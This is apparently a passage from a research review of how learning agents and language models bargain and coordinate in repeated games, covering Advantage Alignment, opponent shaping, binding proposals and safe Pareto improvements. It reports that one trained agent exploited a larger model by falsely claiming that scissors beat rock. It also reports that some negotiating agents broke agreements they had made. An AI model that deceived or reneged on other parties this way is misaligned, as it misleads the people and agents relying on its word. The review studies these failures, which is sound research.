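A norm-adaptive agent depends on a list of welfare functions that its designer writes in advance. Other researchers have tried to improve training so that agents learn to cooperate through play. Their methods now produce cooperation in many social dilemmas, and some reach efficient outcomes in bargaining problems when the partners train together. But none of the experiments below pairs separately trained agents in a repeated game where impartial standards conflict, the setting where the 2021 agents failed.

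How much a result shows about bargaining depends on whether the game was a bargaining problem, whether its payoffs were asymmetric, whether the partners trained separately, and which standard of fairness was built into the method.

### The successors to LOLA

LOLA adjusts a policy by predicting the other player's next learning step. Zhao's 2022 method, POLA, makes each agent's rewarding actions more likely but penalises changing its behaviour too much in one update. Because the penalty depends on behaviour and not on the network's parameters, two networks that behave identically get equivalent updates.

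Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) introduced LOQA, which assumes that the opponent is more likely to choose an action the more reward it expects to follow. LOQA doesn't predict learning steps. If an agent defects whenever its opponent has just defected, defection becomes less rewarding for the opponent, so the opponent should defect less. The agent can estimate this effect from the games it has played.

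LOQA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, they averaged about 0.3 when playing each other, compared with 0.35 for two unconditional cooperators. Against a constant defector, they averaged −0.05. POLA agents did about as well against the defector (−0.03) but took eight hours to train, compared with two for LOQA.

Both games are symmetric social dilemmas. Aghajohari and colleagues cited this symmetry to justify training each agent against itself and its earlier versions. They also tested the agents in a league with partners they had not trained with, which came from other methods. However, the games gave these partners no reason to favor a different form of cooperation.

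Advantage Alignment simplifies the calculation further. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent expected. Ordinary training makes Player 1 more likely to repeat an action in proportion to his own advantage in that round, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …],

where β sets the strength of the added term. If recent rounds went well for Player 1, training favours actions that benefit Player 2. If they went badly, it favours actions that hurt her.

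This rule has mixed effects in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Suppose both friends currently choose at random, β is 1 and γ is 0.96. The table shows how strongly the first training step pushes each friend's choice in the second round after each possible outcome of the first round.

| First round | Push on Player 1 | Push on Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any result, ordinary learning | 0.50 towards Bach | 0.25 towards Stravinsky |
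| Both at Bach | 0.08 towards Stravinsky | 0.13 towards Stravinsky |
| Both at Stravinsky | 0.38 towards Bach | 0.33 towards Bach |
| Different concerts | 0.85 towards Bach | 0.60 towards Stravinsky |

After the friends meet at one concert, training pushes both towards the other, which could lead them to take turns. After they miss each other, it pushes each harder towards their own favourite, because the rule responds to a miss as it would to a defection. Agents trained together may learn to avoid that first miss, but they may still miss each other when paired with strangers. The calculation covers only the first training step, so it doesn't show what fully trained agents would do.

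### When choosing an algorithm becomes a dilemma

A good training method helps only if principals choose to use it. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, treated this choice as a separate game. In his main experiments, each agent could predict how the other would play against it. To stop the agents from predicting each other's predictions forever, he required each to ignore the prediction at least 0.1% of the time.

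Such agents robustly learned to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma when they used LOLA or a more cautious variant called SOS. SOS weakens the part of LOLA's update meant to influence the other player's learning whenever that part would make learning unstable. In Chicken, however, each agent tried to get the other to give way, and sometimes both drove straight ahead.

Hutter illustrated the principals' problem with a simpler game that involves no predictions. The players choose numbers x and y and receive

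−(x + y)² + 2x and −(x + y)² + 2y.

Each learner gains by raising its number if the other responds by lowering its own. The total payoff is highest, at 0.5, when x + y = 0.5. Two SOS learners settle where x + y = 1, for a total of 0. At the step size used in the simulations, two LOLA learners settle where x + y is about 1.31, for a total of −0.82, because each assumes the other will lower its number.

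When a LOLA learner meets an SOS learner, the LOLA learner keeps raising its number and the SOS learner keeps lowering its own, so the LOLA learner gains at the other's expense. In the simulations, this made the choice of algorithm a prisoner's dilemma, because each principal did better with LOLA whichever algorithm the other chose, but both did better if both chose SOS than if both chose LOLA.

Cooperation was easier to achieve in the principals' game than in the agents' game when the agents faced a prisoner's dilemma, but not when they faced Chicken. A company may therefore have good reason to avoid a conciliatory training method, even if everyone would benefit from all companies using it.

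Hutter also looked briefly at an asymmetric bargaining problem. One player proposes to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2 in their own favour, and the other can reject the unequal offer, leaving both with nothing. A LOLA responder sometimes learns to reject the unequal offer more often, because this encourages fair offers, while an SOS responder always learns to accept it. But the standards don't conflict here, since both splits have the same total and the even one has the larger minimum and product.

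### Language models that divide coins

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) adapted Advantage Alignment to language models. It first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy, even when they had started out fairly cooperative.

One of their games, Trust-and-Split, has ten rounds. In each round, each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other player values each at 1. The players exchange messages, then simultaneously claim some of the coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to their claims.

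Both players do best over time if they report their hands honestly and always give all the coins to the player with the winning hand. Each then averages 50 per round. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins per round and averages 27.5. The table shows the results for a language model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over eight training runs.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
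|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Ordinary learner | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the total | Trained on the total | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on the total | Ordinary learner | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained on the total | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Ordinary learner | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained to maximize total reward did very well with each other but lost badly to greedy agents. Advantage Alignment agents did somewhat less well with each other but lost much less to greedy ones. They also took a little more than their share from partners who always cooperated.

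Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to beat fixed opponents. After about 50 training steps, a new agent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort. In some games it falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, cooperation was the best strategy a new agent could learn.

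In a second game, where the players divide three kinds of item without talking, Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8 with each other, about 86% of the maximum. Two greedy agents averaged 82.5. When the Advantage Alignment agents were trained without playing against stored earlier versions of themselves, their average fell to 82.7.

These are strong results about temptation, but both games avoid the hardest parts of bargaining. First, incompatible claims can't prevent a deal. Under the proportional rule, the players who claimed 6.25 and 5 hours on a ten-hour machine would get about 5.56 and 4.44.

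Second, the two players have equal chances of drawing the winning hand. In a single round of Trust-and-Split, the utilitarian function gives all ten coins to the winning hand, for payoffs of (100, 0), while the egalitarian function gives it less than one coin. If neither player gets anything without a deal, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions give each player five coins, which is also what two greedy agents get. Over many rounds, though, giving all ten coins to the winning hand is best under every function, because each player then averages 50.

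### Steering a learner towards one's own favourite

Opponent shaping is the attempt to influence how another agent learns, and ShapeLLM applies it to language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) had a small model, the shaper, play against an ordinary learner. The learner updated its policy after every 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after five such blocks. The shaper's prompt included a running count of past outcomes, so it could track how the learner's behaviour changed and learn what caused the changes.

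In the researchers' version of Chicken, each player gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. The table covers this game and two others, and compares the shaper with a baseline of two ordinary learners.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper and ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
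| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, shaping helped both players by leading them to the outcome they both preferred. In Chicken, it only changed who benefited, because every pair of ordinary learners had already settled on an efficient outcome in which one player swerved. In each of those runs, one player got about 3 and the other about 1, but the winner varied between runs, so both averaged 2. The total was about 4 with or without a shaper.

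When neither player shapes the other's learning, the result can depend on arbitrary details. In a further test, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners extra information about past play. That learner won 80% of the runs when both players' actions were labelled S and G, but lost every run when the researchers relabelled the other player's actions N and M. The new labels changed how often the other player swerved at the start, and training preserved the early advantage.

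The researchers tested each shaper with the ordinary learner it had trained against. A shaper works by influencing how its partner learns, so it would have no such influence over an unfamiliar partner with a fixed policy. Two shapers paired with each other might do much worse, as two LOLA agents did in Chicken.

### Binding proposals

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lets agents make binding agreements. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals, and accepts or rejects the full set. If all accept, the environment carries out the proposed actions. Otherwise each agent acts independently.

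During training, an agent takes into account how its proposal affects the others' willingness to accept. An optional penalty discourages packages that would leave any agent worse off than if it had acted independently. Zhu and colleagues compared the method with independent learning, a mediator that maximises the total payoff, and contracts that transfer rewards between agents.

Agents with binding proposals learned mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, while independent learners and agents with contracts ended up defecting. A mediator without constraints came second. Agents with binding proposals learned to reject proposals in which they would cooperate while the other agent defected, so a partner that always proposed to defect could not exploit them.

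Another of Zhu and colleagues' games poses a bargaining problem. Each player can give way or insist. If only one gives way, that player loses 1 and the other gains 2. Otherwise both get 0. No agreement about a single round helps both, so the researchers let the agents commit to several rounds at once. The agents learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round, and did much better than those trained with the other methods.

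But the ban on harmful agreements doesn't explain why the players split the gains equally. If Player 1 wins in a fraction t of the rounds, their average payoffs are 3t − 1 for Player 1 and 2 − 3t for Player 2. Neither loses from the agreement as long as t is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the payoffs always add up to 1. Equal turns are the obvious choice only because the game is symmetric.

The same penalty would not determine which outcome the players choose in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Without an agreement, players in the equilibrium where both randomise average 4/3 and 2/3. Both would do better by always going to Bach together, always going to Stravinsky together, or following any mixture of the two. But each player could still reject packages until the other proposed their favourite.

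### Letting the total decide

In *Phi-Actor-Critic*, Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026) wanted agents to reach a correlated equilibrium that is also good for the group. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal, such as a coin toss, recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation.

A network with information about all the agents during training predicts each agent's regret, defined here as how much the agent could have gained by switching to another action. Training aims to maximise the total payoff while keeping each agent's regret below 0.15, and increases the penalty on any agent that exceeds this limit.

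In Lee and colleagues' version of Chicken, each player gets 3 if both cooperate. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither cooperates, both get 0. Lee and colleagues report that their method led to balanced play, while standard methods often drifted towards one-sided or unstable outcomes. They argue that limiting each agent's regret discourages one-sided outcomes because the player who yields has high regret.

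The payoffs contradict this explanation. Neither player regrets a one-sided outcome, because the one who yields gets 1 and would get 0 by insisting, while the other gets 4 and would get 3 by yielding. Mutual cooperation does create regret, because each player could gain 1 by defecting, unless the threat of later retaliation removes that gain. The balance is more likely due to the total payoff, which is 6 for mutual cooperation and 5 for a one-sided outcome.

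A different set of payoffs would remove this advantage. In the Chicken game used to test ShapeLLM, both kinds of outcome have a total of 4, so the total gives no reason to prefer either. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, Bach always has the higher total. Player 2 gets 1 there and would get 0 by leaving, so she has no regret. A designer who chose to maximise the total under regret limits would therefore settle the dispute in Player 1's favour, and the limits would not protect Player 2.

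How good the method's other results look also depends on the standard used. The table gives averages over five runs of Commons Harvest. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, where 0 means equal rewards, and the combined score is roughly the total reward multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient.

| Method | Total reward | Gini coefficient | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Actor-Critic | 134.33 | 0.26 | 99.41 |
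| MAPPO, a standard method | 116.55 | 0.18 | 95.48 |
| QMIX, a standard method | 94.49 | 0.40 | 59.27 |

Phi-Actor-Critic has the highest total reward, but MAPPO divides the rewards more equally. Which of the two ranks higher on the combined score depends on the weight given to equality, and the difference between their scores is small compared with the variation between MAPPO's runs.

Maximising the total reward also makes an agent vulnerable to partners that don't, as in Trust-and-Split. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding their shaper with the total in the prisoner's dilemma, but this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects.

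### Training partners and strangers

Most of the efficient outcomes above come from training partners, not strangers. The table gives the answers to the four questions for each method.

| Method | Bargaining problem? | Asymmetric payoffs? | Separately trained partners? | Built-in standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLA and LOQA | no | no | yes, from other methods | none, own reward |
| LOLA and SOS in Hutter's tests | yes | in the $10 game | no | none, own reward |
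| Advantage Alignment for language models | within a round | within a round | only agents of other kinds | own reward, adjusted for reciprocity |
| ShapeLLM | yes, Chicken | no | no | none, own reward |
| Binding proposals | yes, over several rounds | no | no | nobody loses from a deal |
| Phi-Actor-Critic | yes, Chicken | not in Chicken | no | largest total |

The language-model experiment comes closest to a full test. Piche and colleagues paired Advantage Alignment agents with cooperative and greedy agents from other training processes, but never with Advantage Alignment agents from a different run. In Trust-and-Split, six of the eight runs produced agents that cooperate with their own training partners, and the other two ended in greedy play. If agents from different runs met, only 15 of the 28 possible pairings would match two cooperative agents, and some of those agents might still be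 incompatible.

These agents may well be compatible, because they all started from the same model and negotiate in English. Agents from different developers would have less in common. When Piche and colleagues applied their training settings to a model from another family, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

A small change would also make the game a test of competing standards. Suppose Player 1 has the winning hand in three rounds out of four. Always giving the coins to the player with the winning hand would yield averages of 75 and 25, the largest possible total. Two greedy players would average 38.75 and 16.25. For both players to gain equally over that result, Player 2 would have to keep a third of the coins whenever Player 1 has the winning hand, for averages of 50 and 27.5. If Player 1 is utilitarian and Player 2 is egalitarian, Player 1 might punish Player 2 as greedy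 for keeping what she regards as her share.

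## How do language models bargain without special training?

A company can deploy a language model without further training, using only a prompt describing the task. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way in repeated Bach or Stravinsky. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option and did not take turns, even with a partner that alternated. It did better when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

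In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 newer models from seven developers on 38 games. In one of them, a Bach or Stravinsky game, a player earns 10 when both choose its favourite and 7 when both choose its partner's. One of the partners alternates between the two options. A model that always chooses its own favourite with this partner averages 5 per round, but it would average 8.5 by following the partner's pattern.

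Affonso gives no separate result for this game, so it is unclear whether the newer models took turns. The coordination scores, which range only from 0.62 to 0.85, combine this game with the stag hunt, a focal-point game and matching pennies. In matching pennies, one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ, so two skilled players match half the time. Including matching pennies pulls the scores of all competent models towards the middle.

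### Predicting the other player

Predicting the other player's next move is more useful in Bach or Stravinsky than in the prisoner's dilemma. If Player 1 correctly predicts that Player 2 will go to Stravinsky, his best reply in that round is to go too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it is to defect even if he predicts cooperation.

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) studies agents that predict the next move and give the best reply to it. Kang proves that if the game continues indefinitely and the agents learn to predict each other, they eventually play an equilibrium of the single-round game in every round. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, they would eventually go to the same concert every time.

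However, the agents may never learn to predict each other. Suppose each friend expects the other to repeat their last choice. If both start with their own favourite, both then switch to the other's concert, miss each other again, and switch back. Kang rules this out by assuming that each agent initially gives the other's true strategy some probability and updates its beliefs correctly.

Kang also describes a more far-sighted method. The agent estimates from past play how likely various strategies are, draws one according to those probabilities, and plans its best long-run reply to it. Kang tested both methods in five repeated games with Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small model, and reports that the simulations confirmed the theory. One of its predictions is that looking only one move ahead will generally not sustain cooperation that depends on later rewards and punishments.

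These results concern whether agents reach an equilibrium but not which one. Kang also simulated the model only with itself, using the same method on both sides.

### Identical copies that cannot talk

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies of the same model can coordinate in a single round without communicating. They told each copy that the other player was running the same model, showed it the payoffs, and instructed it to maximise its own reward. They tested 13 models, with 12 to 30 trials per game.

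The score compares the players' joint payoff with what they would get in the worst equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. A score of 0 means they do as well as in that equilibrium, 1 means they get the best possible joint payoff, and -1 means they get the worst. In symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the friends would score 0 on average if each chose their favourite with probability 3/5.

Two commercial models did best overall. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four kinds, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included Bach or Stravinsky. Some of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse, with Gemma 4 e4B scoring -0.88.

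If both copies always commit to one option, the score in a game with two options is the share of trials in which they meet minus the share in which they don't. A score of 0.47 to 0.60 then means they meet in roughly three quarters of trials, and a score of -0.88 means they meet in only 6%. They would meet in 50% of trials if each copy chose by tossing its own coin.

A result so far below chance suggests that each copy of Gemma 4 e4B chose its own favourite. The instruction to maximise their own reward may have encouraged this. Copies that reason identically choose the same option in a pure coordination game, but in Bach or Stravinsky they go to different concerts if each chooses its favourite.

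Sinishaw and colleagues say such failures happen because nothing distinguishes the copies. This explanation fits games with interchangeable players, but here the players have different favourites, and one is Player 1 and the other is Player 2. If both copies followed the rule "go to Player 1's favourite", they would always meet. They would also get a perfect score, because the score counts only the joint payoff, but Player 2 would get the smaller share every time.

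### Dividing disks with people

A natural convention can help even when players want different things. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses a game called the Bargaining Table, in which two players have positions on a 9-by-9 board that also holds disks of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree about a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value.

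Each disk is a small game of Bach or Stravinsky. A disk worth 10 gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) if the players agree, and (-2, -2) if they don't. With ten disks, the players can agree on all of them in 1,024 ways. An obvious convention is to give each disk to the nearer player.

The researchers had two sizes of GPT-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play against choices that university students had made in an earlier experiment. Using recorded choices instead of live opponents makes little difference because the players choose at the same time, although people might choose differently if they knew they were playing a machine. In each cell, the first number is the model's average payoff and the second is the person's.

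| Prompt | GPT-oss-20B | GPT-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 28.47, 18.81 | 28.53, 32.03 |
| Greedy | 25.25, 15.00 | 27.32, 31.51 |
| Cooperative | 29.93, 18.10 | 29.10, 32.89 |

Given only the rules, the larger model earned almost exactly what the smaller one did, but the person playing with it earned 13 more than the person playing with the smaller model, so the benefit of the better model went almost entirely to the person. Prompting the models to be greedy lowered their own payoffs at both sizes, probably because claiming the same disk lowers both players' payoffs.

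More reasoning did not help much either. With the rules-only prompt, the model's payoff, averaged over the two sizes, rose from 28.20 at the lowest reasoning setting to 28.98 at the highest, while the person's payoff fell slightly.

Aharon and colleagues found that the models played most like a program that gives each disk to the nearer player. This convention resolves the conflict only if both players accept the resulting split. If one player were nearer to most of the valuable disks, an agent that followed the convention could clash with one that wanted equal shares.

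### When different models did better than identical ones

A negotiation study from May 2026 found that agents from different developers did better together than copies of one agent when the agents' goals conflicted. The experiments with trained agents suggest the opposite.

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had two agents buy resources from a shared supply. Each agent has its own budget and three private projects. For example, a project might turn three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. Each agent can send up to five messages, then both place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders for any resource exceed the supply, neither gets anything that round. Each game has four rounds.

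The researchers varied how much the projects competed for the same resources. At the highest level of conflict, the agents could together earn at most about half the sum of what each could earn alone. For example, if each could earn 100 alone, they could earn only about 100 between them. The table shows the results at this level, with 40 games per pairing.

| Pair | Joint reward, share of best possible | Rounds lost to excess orders | Rounds with the best joint result |
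|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 68.2% | 22.7% | 38.4% |
| Two Sonnet 4.5 | 63.7% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Two Qwen 3.5 Flash | 56.8% | 38.8% | 32.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini | 79.8% | 10.6% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74.0% | 16.9% | 31.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 29.4% | 21.9% |

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini did much better together than either did with a copy of itself, because they lost fewer rounds. In the rounds they did not lose, the mixed pair earned about 89% of the best possible reward, two copies of GPT-5 Mini earned about 88%, and two copies of Sonnet 4.5 earned about 91%.

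The same mixed pair also did best when the projects were fully compatible, with 97.9% of the best possible reward. But another mixed pair, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, earned 87.4%, less than the 94.0% earned by two copies of GPT-5 Mini. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help when goals conflict, while individual ability matters more when goals are compatible.

Pairing different models could help because one gives way more readily than the other. Sonnet 4.5 accepted 44% of explicit proposals about what it should take, while GPT-5 Mini accepted 21%. As in Chicken, a pair with one firm player and one flexible player can avoid a collision. Qwen 3.5 Flash fits this explanation less well. It accepted 32%, about equally far from the other two, but only its pairing with GPT-5 Mini clearly did better than both models did with their own copies.

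If the explanation is right, some of the improvement may have required a worse outcome for Sonnet 4.5's principal. The joint reward doesn't show how the two agents divided it.

### Do different models follow different norms?

Two models from different companies can follow the same norm. The tit-for-tat agents of 2021 were trained separately, but they clashed only when their welfare functions differed. Yao and colleagues varied the models but did not give them different welfare functions.

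Impartial standards are also unlikely to conflict in their scenarios. Both agents could earn the same amount alone, and the best joint outcomes could favour either agent by the same amount. Taking turns over several rounds with the same projects would therefore give the largest total and treat both alike. The study is good evidence that different origins alone need not prevent agreement, but it doesn't test a utilitarian agent against an egalitarian one.

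Exchanging messages also made a large difference. In a smaller test with identical copies at the highest level of conflict, agents that could not exchange messages earned 18.0% of the best possible reward and lost 78% of rounds to excess orders. With messages, the average reward rose to 63.2%. Because the test without messages used only identical copies, it is unclear whether mixed pairs would keep their advantage without them.

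Even with messages, the agents rarely took turns. In games where the projects stayed the same, the agent with the higher reward changed between consecutive rounds 16.3% of the time, and the agents alternated over all four rounds in 2.2% of cases. These figures include games with compatible goals, where taking turns is unnecessary. Still, it is not clear that later models have overcome GPT-4's difficulty with taking turns. In *Compromise or Alternation?*, people took turns more often than they did anything else, though they had 20 rounds to establish the pattern.

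Some negotiations failed after the agents had reached an agreement. Yao and colleagues used a language model to label the transcripts, and it found an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of the rounds lost because orders exceeded the supply. In some of these rounds, an agent proposed a division and then ignored it when working out its order. In others, an agent returned to the plan that would have been best for itself. The labels agreed only moderately with human judgements, and the researchers did not separate mistakes from deliberate cheating. At least some of these cases look like mistakes, because an agent that breaks a deal and exceeds the supply also loses its own reward.

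Private information explains only part of the losses. When GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash could see each other's projects, the share of lost rounds fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, averaged over all levels of conflict, and the joint reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the best possible. But the agents did not reliably reach the best joint result more often. After a merely acceptable round, they repeated the same plan 46.7% of the time, compared with 23.1% when the projects were private.

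### People, language models and Bayesian agents

Bargainers can reach a similar total in very different ways. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with language models and with Bayesian agents, programs that update explicit probabilities as they learn. The language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024.

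Groups of three traded coloured chips, starting with ten of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. Players took turns proposing trades, with nine proposals per game.

Suppose two players both value a green chip at 50 cents, but one values a blue chip at 20 cents and the other values it at 90 cents. If the first player sells five blue chips for five green ones, the seller gains $1.50 and the buyer gains $2.00. If the price is eight green chips instead, the seller gains $3.00 and the buyer gains 50 cents. Each trade benefits both players and creates a total gain of $3.50, but the seller prefers the second trade and the buyer prefers the first.

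The Bayesian agents started with a range of possible values for the other players and discarded those that did not fit what the others accepted or refused. They then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves. They achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, language models achieved 62% and people 59%. GPT-4o did about as well as people overall, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

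GPT-4o made cautious offers that left a lot for the other side, and other copies of the model usually accepted them. People made offers that looked fairer but met more refusals. The Bayesian agents were the most self-interested and also met many refusals, yet they produced the largest total, probably because a refusal wasted only one of nine proposals and gave the others information about the players' values. Asking for a lot would be riskier if a refusal ended the talks.

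Qian and colleagues had the members of each group bargain only with each other. A model that makes generous offers does well with copies that do the same, but it might do much worse with a Bayesian agent that keeps most of the gain for itself.

### Does shared training supply shared norms?

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same human text, so they might share conventions that would let them agree even if their developers hadn't coordinated. Agents trained from scratch on a game would lack these conventions.

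The best evidence that language models share conventions comes from pure coordination. Aharon and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered while trying to pick the same answer as others. Models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families matched one another about as well as people did on the Amsterdam questions. People did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where the models tended to choose central options and missed cultural cues. When asked for the most culturally relevant answer, the models matched or exceeded human performance. Models from the same family coordinated better than a mixed group, so their conventions are only partly shared.

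One of Affonso's simple bargaining games also offers some support. Two players each demand a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 100. When models from different developers played each other, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 tokens. Most of these averages are compatible, but the players may still have demanded too much in individual rounds. The models could also waste tokens by demanding too little. If both demanded 32 tokens, they would leave 36 unclaimed.

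Agents can easily settle on an equal division, but it may not fit their situation. In the resource game, Yao and colleagues found that both agents ordered the same quantity of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds. Almost half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result because the agents' projects needed different things.

Evidence on cooperation suggests the opposite. Across ten games that include the prisoner's dilemma, Affonso found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and concluded that a model's developer best predicts how much it cooperates. These two rates are not fully comparable, because Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. But among the 16 models that played each other, rates still ranged from 1.5% to 56.8%.

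The models also responded differently to what the other player had just done.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Such differences matter because two models that agree on a division could still have trouble keeping to it if one forgives mistakes and the other almost never does. Cooperation can also stop in the final round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth.

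These habits vary widely among models from the same developer. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% for OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations. Even if a company tests its agent thoroughly with another company's model, the next version of that model may therefore behave quite differently.

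Still, models differ mostly in how they respond to the temptation to defect, not in how they divide gains. Affonso found that models that cooperated more did not demand smaller shares in bargaining. Affonso's explanation is that models learn strategic reasoning from similar text, while each developer's later training shapes how cooperative they are. This fits the results, but the study did not vary the models' training to test it.

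In tests with identical copies, Gemma 4 e4B almost never coordinated in Bach or Stravinsky, even though the copies share all their training. This is a deeper problem for the shared-training hypothesis. A shared habit helps only if it leads both players to the same outcome, as "give each disk to the nearer player" does. If both players follow "choose my favourite", they aim for different outcomes. Common training data may therefore help where human writing contains a suitable convention, such as an equal split, but do little where people disagree about what is fair.

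Companies that use the same model can also give it different instructions. One could tell it to maximise the total gain and another to insist on equal shares. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly, which suggests that the prompts carried over differences between the people who wrote them.

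## Can agents limit the losses without agreeing who gets what?

A norm-adaptive agent avoids a clash by being ready to give way, but a stubborn partner can exploit that readiness. Agents could instead keep their demands and make the clash less harmful. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could have their representatives hold a lottery, in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Neither country gives up its claim, and both avoid the damage of fighting.

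*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses this example to explain safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game is played that leaves each player at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for players who have representatives play for them. The players jointly tell their representatives to play a version of the game with different actions and payoffs.

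Binding contracts alone don't solve a bargaining problem. Two drivers in Chicken could sign a contract to toss a coin for who swerves, but if each expects the other to swerve anyway, neither will want to sign. A driver who expects to lose may also pretend otherwise to get better terms. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute because it leaves both drivers at least as well off, whichever of them is right about who would swerve.

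### Making a crash less costly in Chicken

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) works through a version of Chicken in which Player 2 has an extra action.

| Chicken with Concede | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | -9, -9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

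Player 2 always gets more by swerving than by conceding, so both players can expect her never to concede, which leaves ordinary Chicken. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, 8, and the players can use it if they can also pay each other.

They do this with a token game, a device from Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). Each player writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. The words have no effect in themselves, but the players have committed in advance to what they will do for each combination of words.

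| Token game | Player 2 writes "Dare" | Player 2 writes "Swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 writes "Dare"** | -2, -2 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 writes "Swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If only Player 1 writes "Dare", he dares and Player 2 concedes, which gives (8, 0). He then pays her 3, making it (5, 3). Payments of 5 and 4 give (3, 5) and (4, 4). If both write "Dare", they draw lots so that both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, which gives each an average payoff of -2 instead of -9.

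Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5. No original payoff is above 5, so none of them falls. The rule also halves the players' incentives, which keeps them in proportion. If the other player dares, swerving saves a player 10 in the original game and 5 in the token game. If the other swerves, daring gains 2 in the original game and 1 in the token game. In both games, therefore, a player does best to dare if the chance that the other dares is below one in six.

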